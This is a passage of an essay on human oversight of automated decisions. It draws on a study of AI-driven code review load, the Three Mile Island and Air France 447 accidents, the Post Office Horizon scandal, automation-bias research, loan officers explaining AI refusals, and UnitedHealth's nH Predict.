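PXDX is old software that matches codes, but generative AI can create the same shortage by producing more work for people to check. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

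Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Reviewers have more pull requests to review whatever the cause, but AI probably does not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier months, and with their colleagues over the same months, and estimated a 1.46-fold gain from AI. Even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

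The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. To check everything in the same number of hours, reviewers would have had to read these larger changes in about half the time each.

People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI tools reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Human reviewers wrote comments on 21 percent of pull requests, down from about 39 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

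Reviewers who approve a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, so these figures do not prove that they were approving code without checking it. They also did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the mandate, the AI-labelled changes received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging.

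Code quality did not visibly collapse. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. If reviewers had suddenly begun to let through much more broken code, at least some of these numbers should have changed noticeably.

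But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the reviewers who decide what to merge have become less thorough. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. A team that used to make 1,000 changes, including 10 reverts, would now make 1,800, including 14 reverts. Its revert rate would fall from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent, even though it had four more changes to undo. Neither rate measures outages, undiscovered bugs or code that is hard to maintain. The evidence also comes from a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

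Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. They do not report how many minutes a review took, or whom the company held responsible when an approved change failed.

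## When the person cannot see what is going wrong

Even with plenty of time, the bank reviewer depends on what her screen shows. Suppose the bank's software records a customer's $2,000 transfer twice, and the fraud model treats the pair as suspicious. The screen may show only a risk score. It may show no warning because the data are too poor to calculate a score, and she may take the blank space to mean the account is safe. Or it may show both transfers with their dates, but she has no original record to check them against.

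In one situation, the screen hides the system's state from the person using it. In another, the screen shows it incorrectly, and in a third, she has no independent way to check it. She could make a mistake in any of these situations, but how much she is to blame depends on what else she could have noticed.

### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from one of its reactors. The reactor shut down automatically, but a core keeps producing heat after a shutdown and needs water around it. A relief valve opened to let out excess pressure, as designed, but then jammed open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

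According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

As Elish notes, the operators also had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level and had to infer it from another tank, the pressurizer, which keeps the pressure steady and normally holds both water and steam. The pressurizer's level rose during the accident even though the reactor was losing water. An article in Physics Today (1980) concluded that the gauge was probably accurate. Even so, the operators could no longer use its reading to judge how much water covered the core.

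Emergency pumps had switched on automatically and were forcing in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

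Cutting the flow was their worst mistake. The pressure was falling while the coolant temperature stayed constant, which, according to the Physics Today article, should have clearly alerted them to a leak. Unlike the technicians who used the Therac-25, these operators had instruments that gave some evidence of what was wrong, but they did not realise their mistake for over four hours.

But the operators would have had to work it out for themselves. The Kemeny Commission noted that the control room displayed the cooling water's pressure and temperature, but nothing directly indicated that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the trivial ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one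 point jammed.

The operators' training was also inadequate, and the written procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until they closed a second valve. They could not see that the relief valve was open, but a better-trained crew might have deduced it.

Other people had already made the deduction. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency water because the pressurizer level was rising. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and somebody closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company wrote in an internal memo that at full power the core would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have been uncovered. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory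 Commission and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator warned the plants before the accident.

A separate dispute about this accident shows why it matters where the information went missing. Two days earlier, workers testing the backup water supply had left some valves closed. Elish writes that no indicator in the control room showed this, but operators told the Kemeny Commission that an out-of-service tag was hanging over the indicator light for one of the emergency feedwater valves. If they were right, the designers had provided the information and the plant's poor housekeeping hid it. A shift supervisor also testified that the room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. With that many lit, an operator has less reason to treat any one light as urgent.

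### The stall warning on Air France Flight 447

Elish thinks the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had enough information to react, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island. The pilots' instruments also misled them.

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the plane switched to Alternate Law, a mode without stall protection. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

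A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle at which the wings meet the air. The stall warning, a synthetic voice that repeats the word "stall", also depends on this *angle of attack*. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, explains the warning's strange behavior. The sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle accurately, so the computers reject their readings when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. Without a valid reading, the warning stops. This speed rule, which was meant to prevent false alarms, caused the silence, although Elish attributes it to the extreme angle itself.

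In the deep stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and were treated as invalid, so the stall warning stopped when the plane was in the most danger. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he apparently reacted by pulling the nose up again, and the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct response, was a mistake.

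This reversal came too late to have caused the stall. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. About two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the angle of attack had reached around 40 degrees. The BEA thought that only an extremely purposeful crew who understood the situation might then have recovered. The on-and-off warning does help explain why the captain, who returned from his rest break about a minute and a half into the emergency, never identified the stall.

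Other misleading signals came earlier and probably did more harm. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared several times. Four seconds before the long stall warning, it reappeared in a mode that indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow it. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before that. No message on the crew's central warning display identified the airspeed problem, and no instrument showed the angle of attack.

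The pilot may also have believed that the plane was flying too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", pulled back the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The plane was shaking, which on an A330 happens only near a stall, but the co-pilots' theoretical training had associated such shaking with both a stall and excessive speed.

The crew still made serious mistakes that the displays did not make unavoidable. They noticed and called out the loss of airspeed readings, but neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which includes switching off the flight directors. The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, although the pilots could not easily tell when to trust it again. One co-pilot had already made the mistake of pulling sharply on the controls before the misleading climb command appeared. The other told him to correct the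 flight path, but gave imprecise instructions and then concentrated on calling the captain back.

The BEA looked at earlier incidents in which stall warnings had sounded after a loss of airspeed readings, and found that other crews also tended to treat the warnings as false. It concluded that other crews could well fail to react to a first, brief warning, as this crew did. That doesn't excuse ignoring a warning for 54 seconds, but the co-pilots' training had hardly prepared them to respond to it. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming, and had never practised manual flying or the airspeed procedure at high altitude.

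French courts have disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were guilty of manslaughter. In 2023 a court acquitted them because, although they had made mistakes, these had not been proven to have caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. According to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*, the court called them "solely and entirely responsible" and imposed the maximum fine of 225,000 euros each. It faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problems and failing to inform crews properly, and Air France for failing to train its pilots.

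The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's list of crew errors, though the BEA does not apportion blame. The presiding judge did not deny that the pilots had contributed, but she objected that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which they acted. The companies knew more about the probes than the pilots did. Air France had begun replacing the probes across its fleet and had modified its first plane two days before the crash. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

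### The Post Office and Horizon

The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 had other instruments they could have compared, but sub-postmasters in the United Kingdom had almost nothing to check their accounting software's figures against. Sub-postmasters run local post offices, often inside a shop, and most are self-employed.

In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began replacing paper accounts with Horizon, a computer system from ICL, a British company that Fujitsu later absorbed. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. The sub-postmaster then counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. The cause could be theft, a mistake at the counter, or an error in Horizon's figure.

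Horizon's figure was sometimes wrong. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer, and the system recorded it four times, so the branch appeared to be short of £24,000 that had never existed. A person can spot a fault like this because it involves one large, memorable sum. If the software had changed a few of the month's thousands of small transactions, the sub-postmaster would have seen only that the total did not match.

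The long-standing standard contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for losses their assistants caused. In practice, the Post Office treated them as liable for any shortfall they could not explain. To find the cause, they could print lists of their branch's transactions, but Fujitsu held the complete records, and sub-postmasters had no way to examine the software.

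From 2005 sub-postmasters also had no way to dispute a figure within Horizon. Before a branch could begin its next trading period, they had to accept the balance and either pay the shortfall or have the Post Office add it to their debt. Some who could not pay declared cash they did not have so that they could open the next morning. The Post Office could then prosecute them for false accounting.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, has described calling the Post Office helpline about a £2,000 shortfall and watching it double as she followed the instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, fought the Post Office in the High Court in 2007 without a lawyer. The judge held that Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He could not,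 and the judge ordered him to repay about £25,000. He also had to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people, and other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service, prosecuted another 283. Some went to prison, including Seema Misra, who was pregnant when a judge sentenced her to 15 months in 2010.

The first real test of Horizon came when 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that, under the standard contract, the Post Office had to prove that a shortfall was a loss for which the sub-postmaster was liable. For years it had wrongly put that burden on sub-postmasters. In December he found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could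 insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew. The court upheld three others because it decided that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases. Reviewing each case was a careful way to separate people who could not have known from people who had done something wrong, but it was slow, and by early 2024 courts had overturned only about 100 convictions.

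In January 2024 a television drama about Bates made the scandal a national issue, and in May Parliament passed an act that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Scotland passed its own act soon after. Ministers accepted that they might clear some people who had stolen money, but they thought this was better than making hundreds of innocent people wait for individual appeals, for which much of the evidence might no longer exist. The UK act excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld.

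In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report, on the human impact and compensation. Williams estimated that about 1,000 people had been wrongly prosecuted and convicted. He found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. He left a detailed examination of who was to blame to a later volume.

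A legal presumption made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon. A defendant could still challenge the computer in principle, but she needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was also prosecuting her, held that evidence.

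In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It wanted to distinguish evidence that software generates, such as an accounting shortfall, from everyday digital material such as text messages. The presumption still stood when the consultation closed that April. Restoring the old requirement would not be enough if prosecutors could meet it with a brief statement that the system was working. A sub-postmaster would have needed the list of known bugs and the full records for her branch.

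### Automation bias

Unlike the many sub-postmasters who knew that something was wrong but could not prove it, people who review AI outputs often have the proof in front of them and do not look for it. This is automation bias, which includes both following a system's bad advice and overlooking a problem because the system has not flagged it, such as an obvious fraud in an account that the model has marked as safe.

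Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both mistakes in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave people a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect and some without. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, and missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even though their other instruments were correct and they had learned to check them.

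Such people aren't necessarily lazy or foolish. If the fraud model is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who agrees with all 300 of its recommendations will be right 285 times and approve 15 mistakes, most of which she may never hear about. Checking feels like wasted effort on most accounts, and nothing on the screen shows her which recommendations are wrong.

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Simply telling reviewers to trust the machine less could therefore replace one kind of error with another, so they need some way to tell good outputs from bad ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that whether a person catches errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the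 person is, and whether the available interventions work.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested what happens when an AI system gets worse while people are using it. Neely (2026) reports its design and main results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

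The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify heart sounds with the help of an AI system. They lowered the system's reliability from 90 percent to 60, then 50, then zero. In the last block they also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent.

Every AI answer in the final block was wrong, so physicians could get a case right only by rejecting the AI's advice. They got slightly more than half of the cases right, so they were not following the AI blindly, but few recognised that the system had broken down. Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that it had got worse, and 18 (37.5 percent) said so when the researchers asked directly. Physicians can apparently reject many individual answers without concluding that something is wrong with the system.

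The study also tested *cognitive forcing*, a popular remedy for automation bias in which a person must form her own view before she sees the AI's answer. It did not improve performance. In the final block, the physicians who formed a view first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Cognitive forcing may have failed because forming a view first protects a reviewer only if she can form a good one, and the conflicting sounds and images may have made that difficult. The mismatch may also have lowered accuracy by itself, in which case the wrong advice did not cause the whole drop. Because only 48 physicians took part, the 13-point gap is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but it is better evidence that organisations should not assume it works.

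The experiment involved a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38 percent of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most systems do. The researchers call their results initial evidence. Neely doubts that a credit officer or a junior lawyer who approves an AI system's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. He may be right, but a sudden failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so the bigger worry is probably a system whose error rate rises from 5 percent to 10 percent over several months.

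An individual reviewer would struggle to see that change. The bank reviewer sees only her own 300 accounts a day and seldom learns which freezes were mistakes. The bank receives every customer complaint and can compare this month's reversals with last month's. The researchers suggest this kind of monitoring, in which an organisation looks for patterns across thousands of decisions.

### Whether explanations help

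Developers often respond to these problems by having the AI system explain its answer, hoping that a reviewer will notice bad reasoning. But a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first asked people to think aloud while using an AI application to answer factual questions. Participants' reliance on an answer seemed to depend on whether it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was consistent, and whether the system gave sources. The researchers then varied these features in a controlled experiment with 308 people.

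Explanations made people rely more on the AI system's answers, whether right or wrong, so they did not help people decide when to trust the system. People relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

Sources can help because they let a person check the answer against something the AI system did not write. An inconsistency helps because it happens to expose a mistake in the system's answer. Developers cannot rely on this, and a better model may produce wrong explanations that are consistent. The experiment tested people answering factual questions, not professionals reviewing cases in their own field, who might be better at spotting a bad explanation.

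In the bank's case, an explanation could make the duplicated transfer harder to catch. The reviewer might see a note beside the account saying that the customer had sent $2,000 twice within a minute, a common pattern in fraud. The note would be clear, relevant and faithful to how the model had reached its score, but it would repeat the error in the data. A link to the payment network's record, which lists one transfer, would help the reviewer more.

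## When the person has no real power to change the outcome

Suppose the bank adds that link. The reviewer opens it, sees one transfer where the fraud model counted two, and knows that the freeze is a mistake. Whether the customer's rent gets paid then depends on what the bank lets the reviewer do about it.

Her screen may have no button for releasing the account, so she can only phone the customer with the news. It may have the button but require her to write a justification for every release and none for a freeze. Or the bank may let her release any account but count her overrides against her.

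### Loan officers who explain refusals

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) gives the clearest account of such jobs. The researchers interviewed 16 people in the United States about the decision systems they used at work. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs the researchers grouped as "management", from crew members at a multinational chain to a recruiting director. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, and the workers demonstrated their systems as they talked.

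The researchers then compared the jobs. They asked who issued the important decision, who could influence it, who had to explain it, and who absorbed the consequences when it went wrong. The answers gave them three roles that an AI system can occupy:

| Role of the AI system | Who decides | What the worker has to do | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Check the system's suggestion and answer for the final decision | Healthcare |
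| Arbiter | The system | Explain the system's decision to a customer | Lending |
| Manager | The system sets the expected course of action | Follow it, or justify departing from it | Scheduling, hiring, marketing, supply chains |

The doctors kept both authority and accountability. A radiologist said that humans still made the final decision and that the AI system stayed in the background. He wanted the system to warn him when a scan differed from its training data, which would give him better information but not more power.

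The bankers, by contrast, told customers whether an automated underwriting system had approved or refused their loans. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one of them said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances who both applied. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only say that he didn't know why and was sorry.

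Lee and colleagues call this *accountability-authority asymmetry*, an arrangement in which workers stay accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide them has shifted partly or fully to an AI system. Because the shift can be partial, the term covers both the loan officer, who has no say, and a recruiter who is allowed to disagree with the system but faces some penalty for doing so.

Their use of "accountable" is also broad, covering anyone who must justify a decision, explain it or absorb its consequences. The bankers had to explain refusals, but none of those quoted described losing pay or a job over one, so their accountability looks much lighter than that of a pilot or a test driver. Having nothing useful to tell an angry customer is still a burden, and the people who chose the underwriting system do not bear it.

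The bankers mostly wanted an explanation they could pass on to customers. One asked which "levers" she needed to pull to turn a refusal into an approval. If she knew that credit card debt had caused the refusal, she could tell the customer to pay off the card and reapply. The customer would then have some influence over the next decision, although the banker would still have no authority over it.

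An explanation would help less when bankers thought the system was wrong. Two branch managers described customers who went bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. In their experience, such bankruptcies did little to predict whether the person would repay a loan. Even though they ran their branches, they had few ways to add that context or change the system's result.

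Sixteen interviews can show that these arrangements exist, but not how common they are. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the roles overlap almost completely with the industries. All the arbiter cases came from lending and all the assistant cases from medicine, so the bankers' needs may have had more to do with banking than with who held the authority. The researchers did not interview customers, designers or the executives who bought the systems. A bank might therefore have had an appeals process that its loan officers had never heard of, although a process they didn't know about probably wouldn't work well.

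### Inventing a reason

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) combined three field studies of experts who could not easily overrule an AI system's decisions but still had to present them to someone. In one study, Mayer visited a large German bank between 2019 and 2025, watched loan consultants work for about 31 days, and talked to 55 consultants and 15 customers.

The consultants used to have a lot of discretion. For example, they could approve a borderline loan at a higher interest rate if they thought the customer was careful with money. In 2017 the bank's management handed these decisions to an AI tool, expecting it to be more consistent and objective and to reduce defaults. The consultants now typed in the customer's data and clicked "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a one-page list of reasons.

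Many of these lists made no sense to the consultants. One consultant described a refusal for "unstable financial situation" when the applicant had an above-average income and no debts. The tool may have picked up something real that he could not see, or it may have been wrong, but he could not find out which or change the answer.

So the consultants often kept the screen turned away from the customer, ignored the list, and made up a reason that sounded like banking, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. "How should the customer know?" one of them said. Mayer watched a consultant tell a man that his credit history was the problem. When the man replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about.

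Mayer and colleagues call this *masking*. The consultants feared that customers would stop coming to them if they learned that software made the decisions. They had some reason to worry, because a customer can type in his own income at home. But masking harmed customers. A man who wrongly believes he was refused because of his credit history will waste time looking for the entry responsible, and the actual problem will still be there when he applies again.

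The consultant could not change the refusal, but nobody made him invent a reason for it, so it seems fair to hold him accountable only for the invented reason. The loan officer who told a customer that he didn't know was no more helpful, but he was honest.

The bank was slow to notice any of this. Customers typically applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years. Those who doubted the explanation tended to assume the consultant knew best, or to try another bank. By 2025 a manager was worried that customers would see no value in a bank with branches and personal advisers.

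Things went better at a biotechnology company that sells seeds. Its seed sorters used to judge quality by look and touch. Then the company brought in machines that photographed, graded and immediately sorted each seed, so the sorters had no chance to object. They still had to explain the results to supply chain managers, who decided which buyer would get which batch. At first the sorters also masked, typically by blaming a poor grade on colour.

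Unlike the bank's customers, the supply chain managers came back and complained that "colour" did not tell them which country to send a batch to. The sorters began to study the machine's images and worked out that certain patterns might mean, for example, that some seeds would sprout late. The sorters also started meeting weekly with the managers, who came to depend on them when a buyer complained.

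Mayer and colleagues conclude that the sorters' authority survived and even grew. By authority they mean that clients accept an expert's decisions and advice, not that the expert has the right to decide. The sorters regained their colleagues' respect and took on validating the models after complaints, which may have given them some influence over later batches. They still could not stop the machine from rejecting the seeds in front of them.

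The study attributes the difference to repeated contact with clients. This is plausible, but the bank and the seed company differ in many other ways. For instance, the sorters explained things to colleagues who shared their employer's interests, while the consultants refused money to strangers.

The third group, recruiters at a consumer goods company, initially welcomed the loss of power because senior managers had never trusted their judgement of candidates, and they could now point to personality scores and graphs. But they lost access to CVs and motivation letters. Before the AI tool arrived, the company had rated recruiters partly on how many of their candidates passed interviews. If the company kept that measure, it was now rating them on the software's choices.

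### When only disagreement needs a reason

The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had the power to disagree with the AI recommendation, but his company treated it as the starting point, and anyone who wanted something else had to explain why to the team. Once the recommendation appeared, he said, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

A little extra work for overriding an AI system is enough to change what people do. Suppose the bank reviewer has to write a three-minute justification each time she releases an account that the fraud model marked for freezing. Twenty justifications would take an hour, in which she could have handled about 37 other accounts at her usual 96 seconds each. Agreeing with the model takes no extra time, so in a doubtful case she has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the customer.

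It is sensible to require a written reason for releasing an account, because releasing a real fraudster's account can cost the bank a lot of money, and a written reason helps others learn from the mistake. But freezing an account requires no written reason, although a wrongful freeze also does damage. A bank that wanted an even-handed reviewer would make the two choices about the same amount of work.

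In less formal workplaces, people may ignore the system. A crew member said somebody came in to check whether staff were following the scheduling software, and nagged them if they weren't. The staff would follow it for a while and then go back to doing what they liked. These workers had more practical power than the loan officers, although nobody had given them the right to use it.

A supply chain analyst in the same study was infuriated when people ignored the system's output, because each person who did so disrupted everyone else's work. He has a point, although the schedule may still be unfair. A schedule only works if most people keep to it, and a worker who sees only her own shift cannot easily judge how a change would affect the others.

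The same crew member wondered why one colleague was "always, always at the bar". He suspected that the software gave stations to whoever was fastest, but he had no way to check. An override might have let him swap one shift, but his complaint was about the rule that produced all of them. Changing that rule takes a different kind of authority, which usually belongs to head office or the software company.

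Supervisors can lose power in this way too. In Lee and colleagues' summary of *Caught in the Loop*, a 2026 study by Özdemir and others, frontline supervisors whose companies use algorithms to direct staff are held accountable for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. *A Taxonomy Of Algorithmic Co-Supervision*, by three members of the same team (Ozdemir, Alizadeh and Benlian, 2026), describes a wider shift from supervisors controlling workers alone to people and algorithms controlling them jointly.

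How much power a supervisor loses probably depends on the workplace. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied warehouse workers and found that managers' interventions were closely tied to the tracking software. This contradicts theorists who expected warehouse managers to have no decisions left to make. Such a manager may therefore be able to act on a worker's complaint, even while saying it's all up to the system.

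### A 1 percent target for nursing-home stays

An employer can also let an employee keep the formal right to disagree but set a target that makes it very risky to use. Former and current staff of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, have accused it of doing this in cases involving sick and elderly patients.

NaviHealth managed care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people. When a patient went into a nursing home to recover from an injury or illness, an algorithm called nH Predict compared her with about six million earlier patients and projected how many days she would need. The plan could then stop paying for her stay, even if her doctor thought she needed longer, and her family would have to pay for the extra days.

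In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressured medical staff to cut off payments in line with the algorithm, according to KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, a summary of STAT's series, says employees had to keep almost exactly to the projected stays or face dismissal. The company's overall target was to keep stays within 1 percent of the projection, reportedly down from 3 percent.

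One percent is a small allowance. If it applied to each patient separately, an employee could extend a projected 20-day stay by less than five hours. If it applied to her whole caseload, she would have a little more freedom. With 50 patients and an average projection of 20 days, she could exceed the projected total of 1,000 days by 10. A single patient who needed two more weeks would put her over that limit, unless she sent others home early.

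UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm, nH Predict, was merely a guide. This could be literally true, since an employee might have been free to disagree with it about any particular patient. But if she could lose her job for disagreeing too often, she would have needed some protection, perhaps from the law, to make much use of that freedom.

The evidence for the target itself is fairly good. Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* reports that STAT relied on internal sources, confidential company documents and court records. However, an award page is meant to praise the journalism, and it gives no figures for how many employees the company disciplined or how many patients went home before they were ready.

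HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes the complaint that the families of two patients filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year more, until he died.

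A widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate comes from the complaint. It alleges that patients won about 90 percent of their appeals, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, out of 10,000 denials, patients would have appealed 20 and won 18. The other 9,980 might have been mostly wrong too, but the 18 successful appeals don't establish that, because patients might have appealed only when the mistake was glaring.

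Other figures in the same article make it even harder to blame the algorithm alone. Federal investigators found that Medicare Advantage plans eventually approved about 95 percent of the nursing-home denials that patients appealed, and 97 percent when naviHealth had processed the request. Both rates reflect badly on the insurers, but naviHealth's is barely higher than the overall rate, so plans seem to have reversed most appealed denials regardless of who processed them.

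In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith, without deciding whether the allegations were true. UnitedHealth says that clinicians, not nH Predict, decide on coverage, and its plan documents told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

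The plaintiffs' contract claim raises the question of what it means for a physician to decide. Cigna's doctors signed PXDX denials in about a second each, which clearly did not give them time to decide. A physician at naviHealth might have had an hour with the file and formed a careful opinion. But if the company expected her answer to match the projection whatever she thought, the patient could learn no more from her signature than from the Cigna doctors' signatures.

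### What a low override rate can hide

Even if people with no real power rarely override a system, a low override rate does not prove that they had none, though a former Polish programme shows why people find that inference convincing. From 2014, software in Poland's public job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which largely determined what help they could get. Staff were allowed to change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the rules behind the system in 2018, and the government dropped the profiling the following year.

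Staff who change fewer than 1 percent of a machine's decisions do not look like they are in charge of it. But the same number can come about in very different ways. Suppose the bank reviewer gets 300 recommendations in a day and overrides three of them, which is also 1 percent:

| What is happening | Wrong recommendations | Mistakes she notices | Mistakes she overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is good and she checks it well | 3 | 3 | 3 |
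| The model is poor and she trusts it too much | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| The model is poor and the bank discourages overrides | 30 | 30 | 3 |

In the top row, the reviewer agrees with the model 297 times because it is right 297 times, so nobody should want her to override it more often. In the middle row, she could have released another 27 accounts but did not spot the mistakes, perhaps because of automation bias or because she had only 96 seconds for each account. In the bottom row, she spotted all 30 mistakes but could not realistically act on 27 of them. Training might help the reviewer in the middle row, but it would not help the one in the bottom row, who already spots the mistakes.

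The bank's log of overrides would be identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, the bank would also need to know how many recommendations were wrong and what the reviewer had thought of them, and the log contains neither. The low rate in Poland is likewise compatible with powerless staff, but also with staff who had no time, believed the software was objective, or thought it mostly got people's profiles right.

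The override rate can also miss disagreement that people express in other ways. The crew members who ignored their schedule did not file an objection first. A loan officer who wants to help a refused customer might lower the amount, resubmit the application and get an approval. The log would contain two decisions by the system and no overrides, even though the loan officer changed the outcome.

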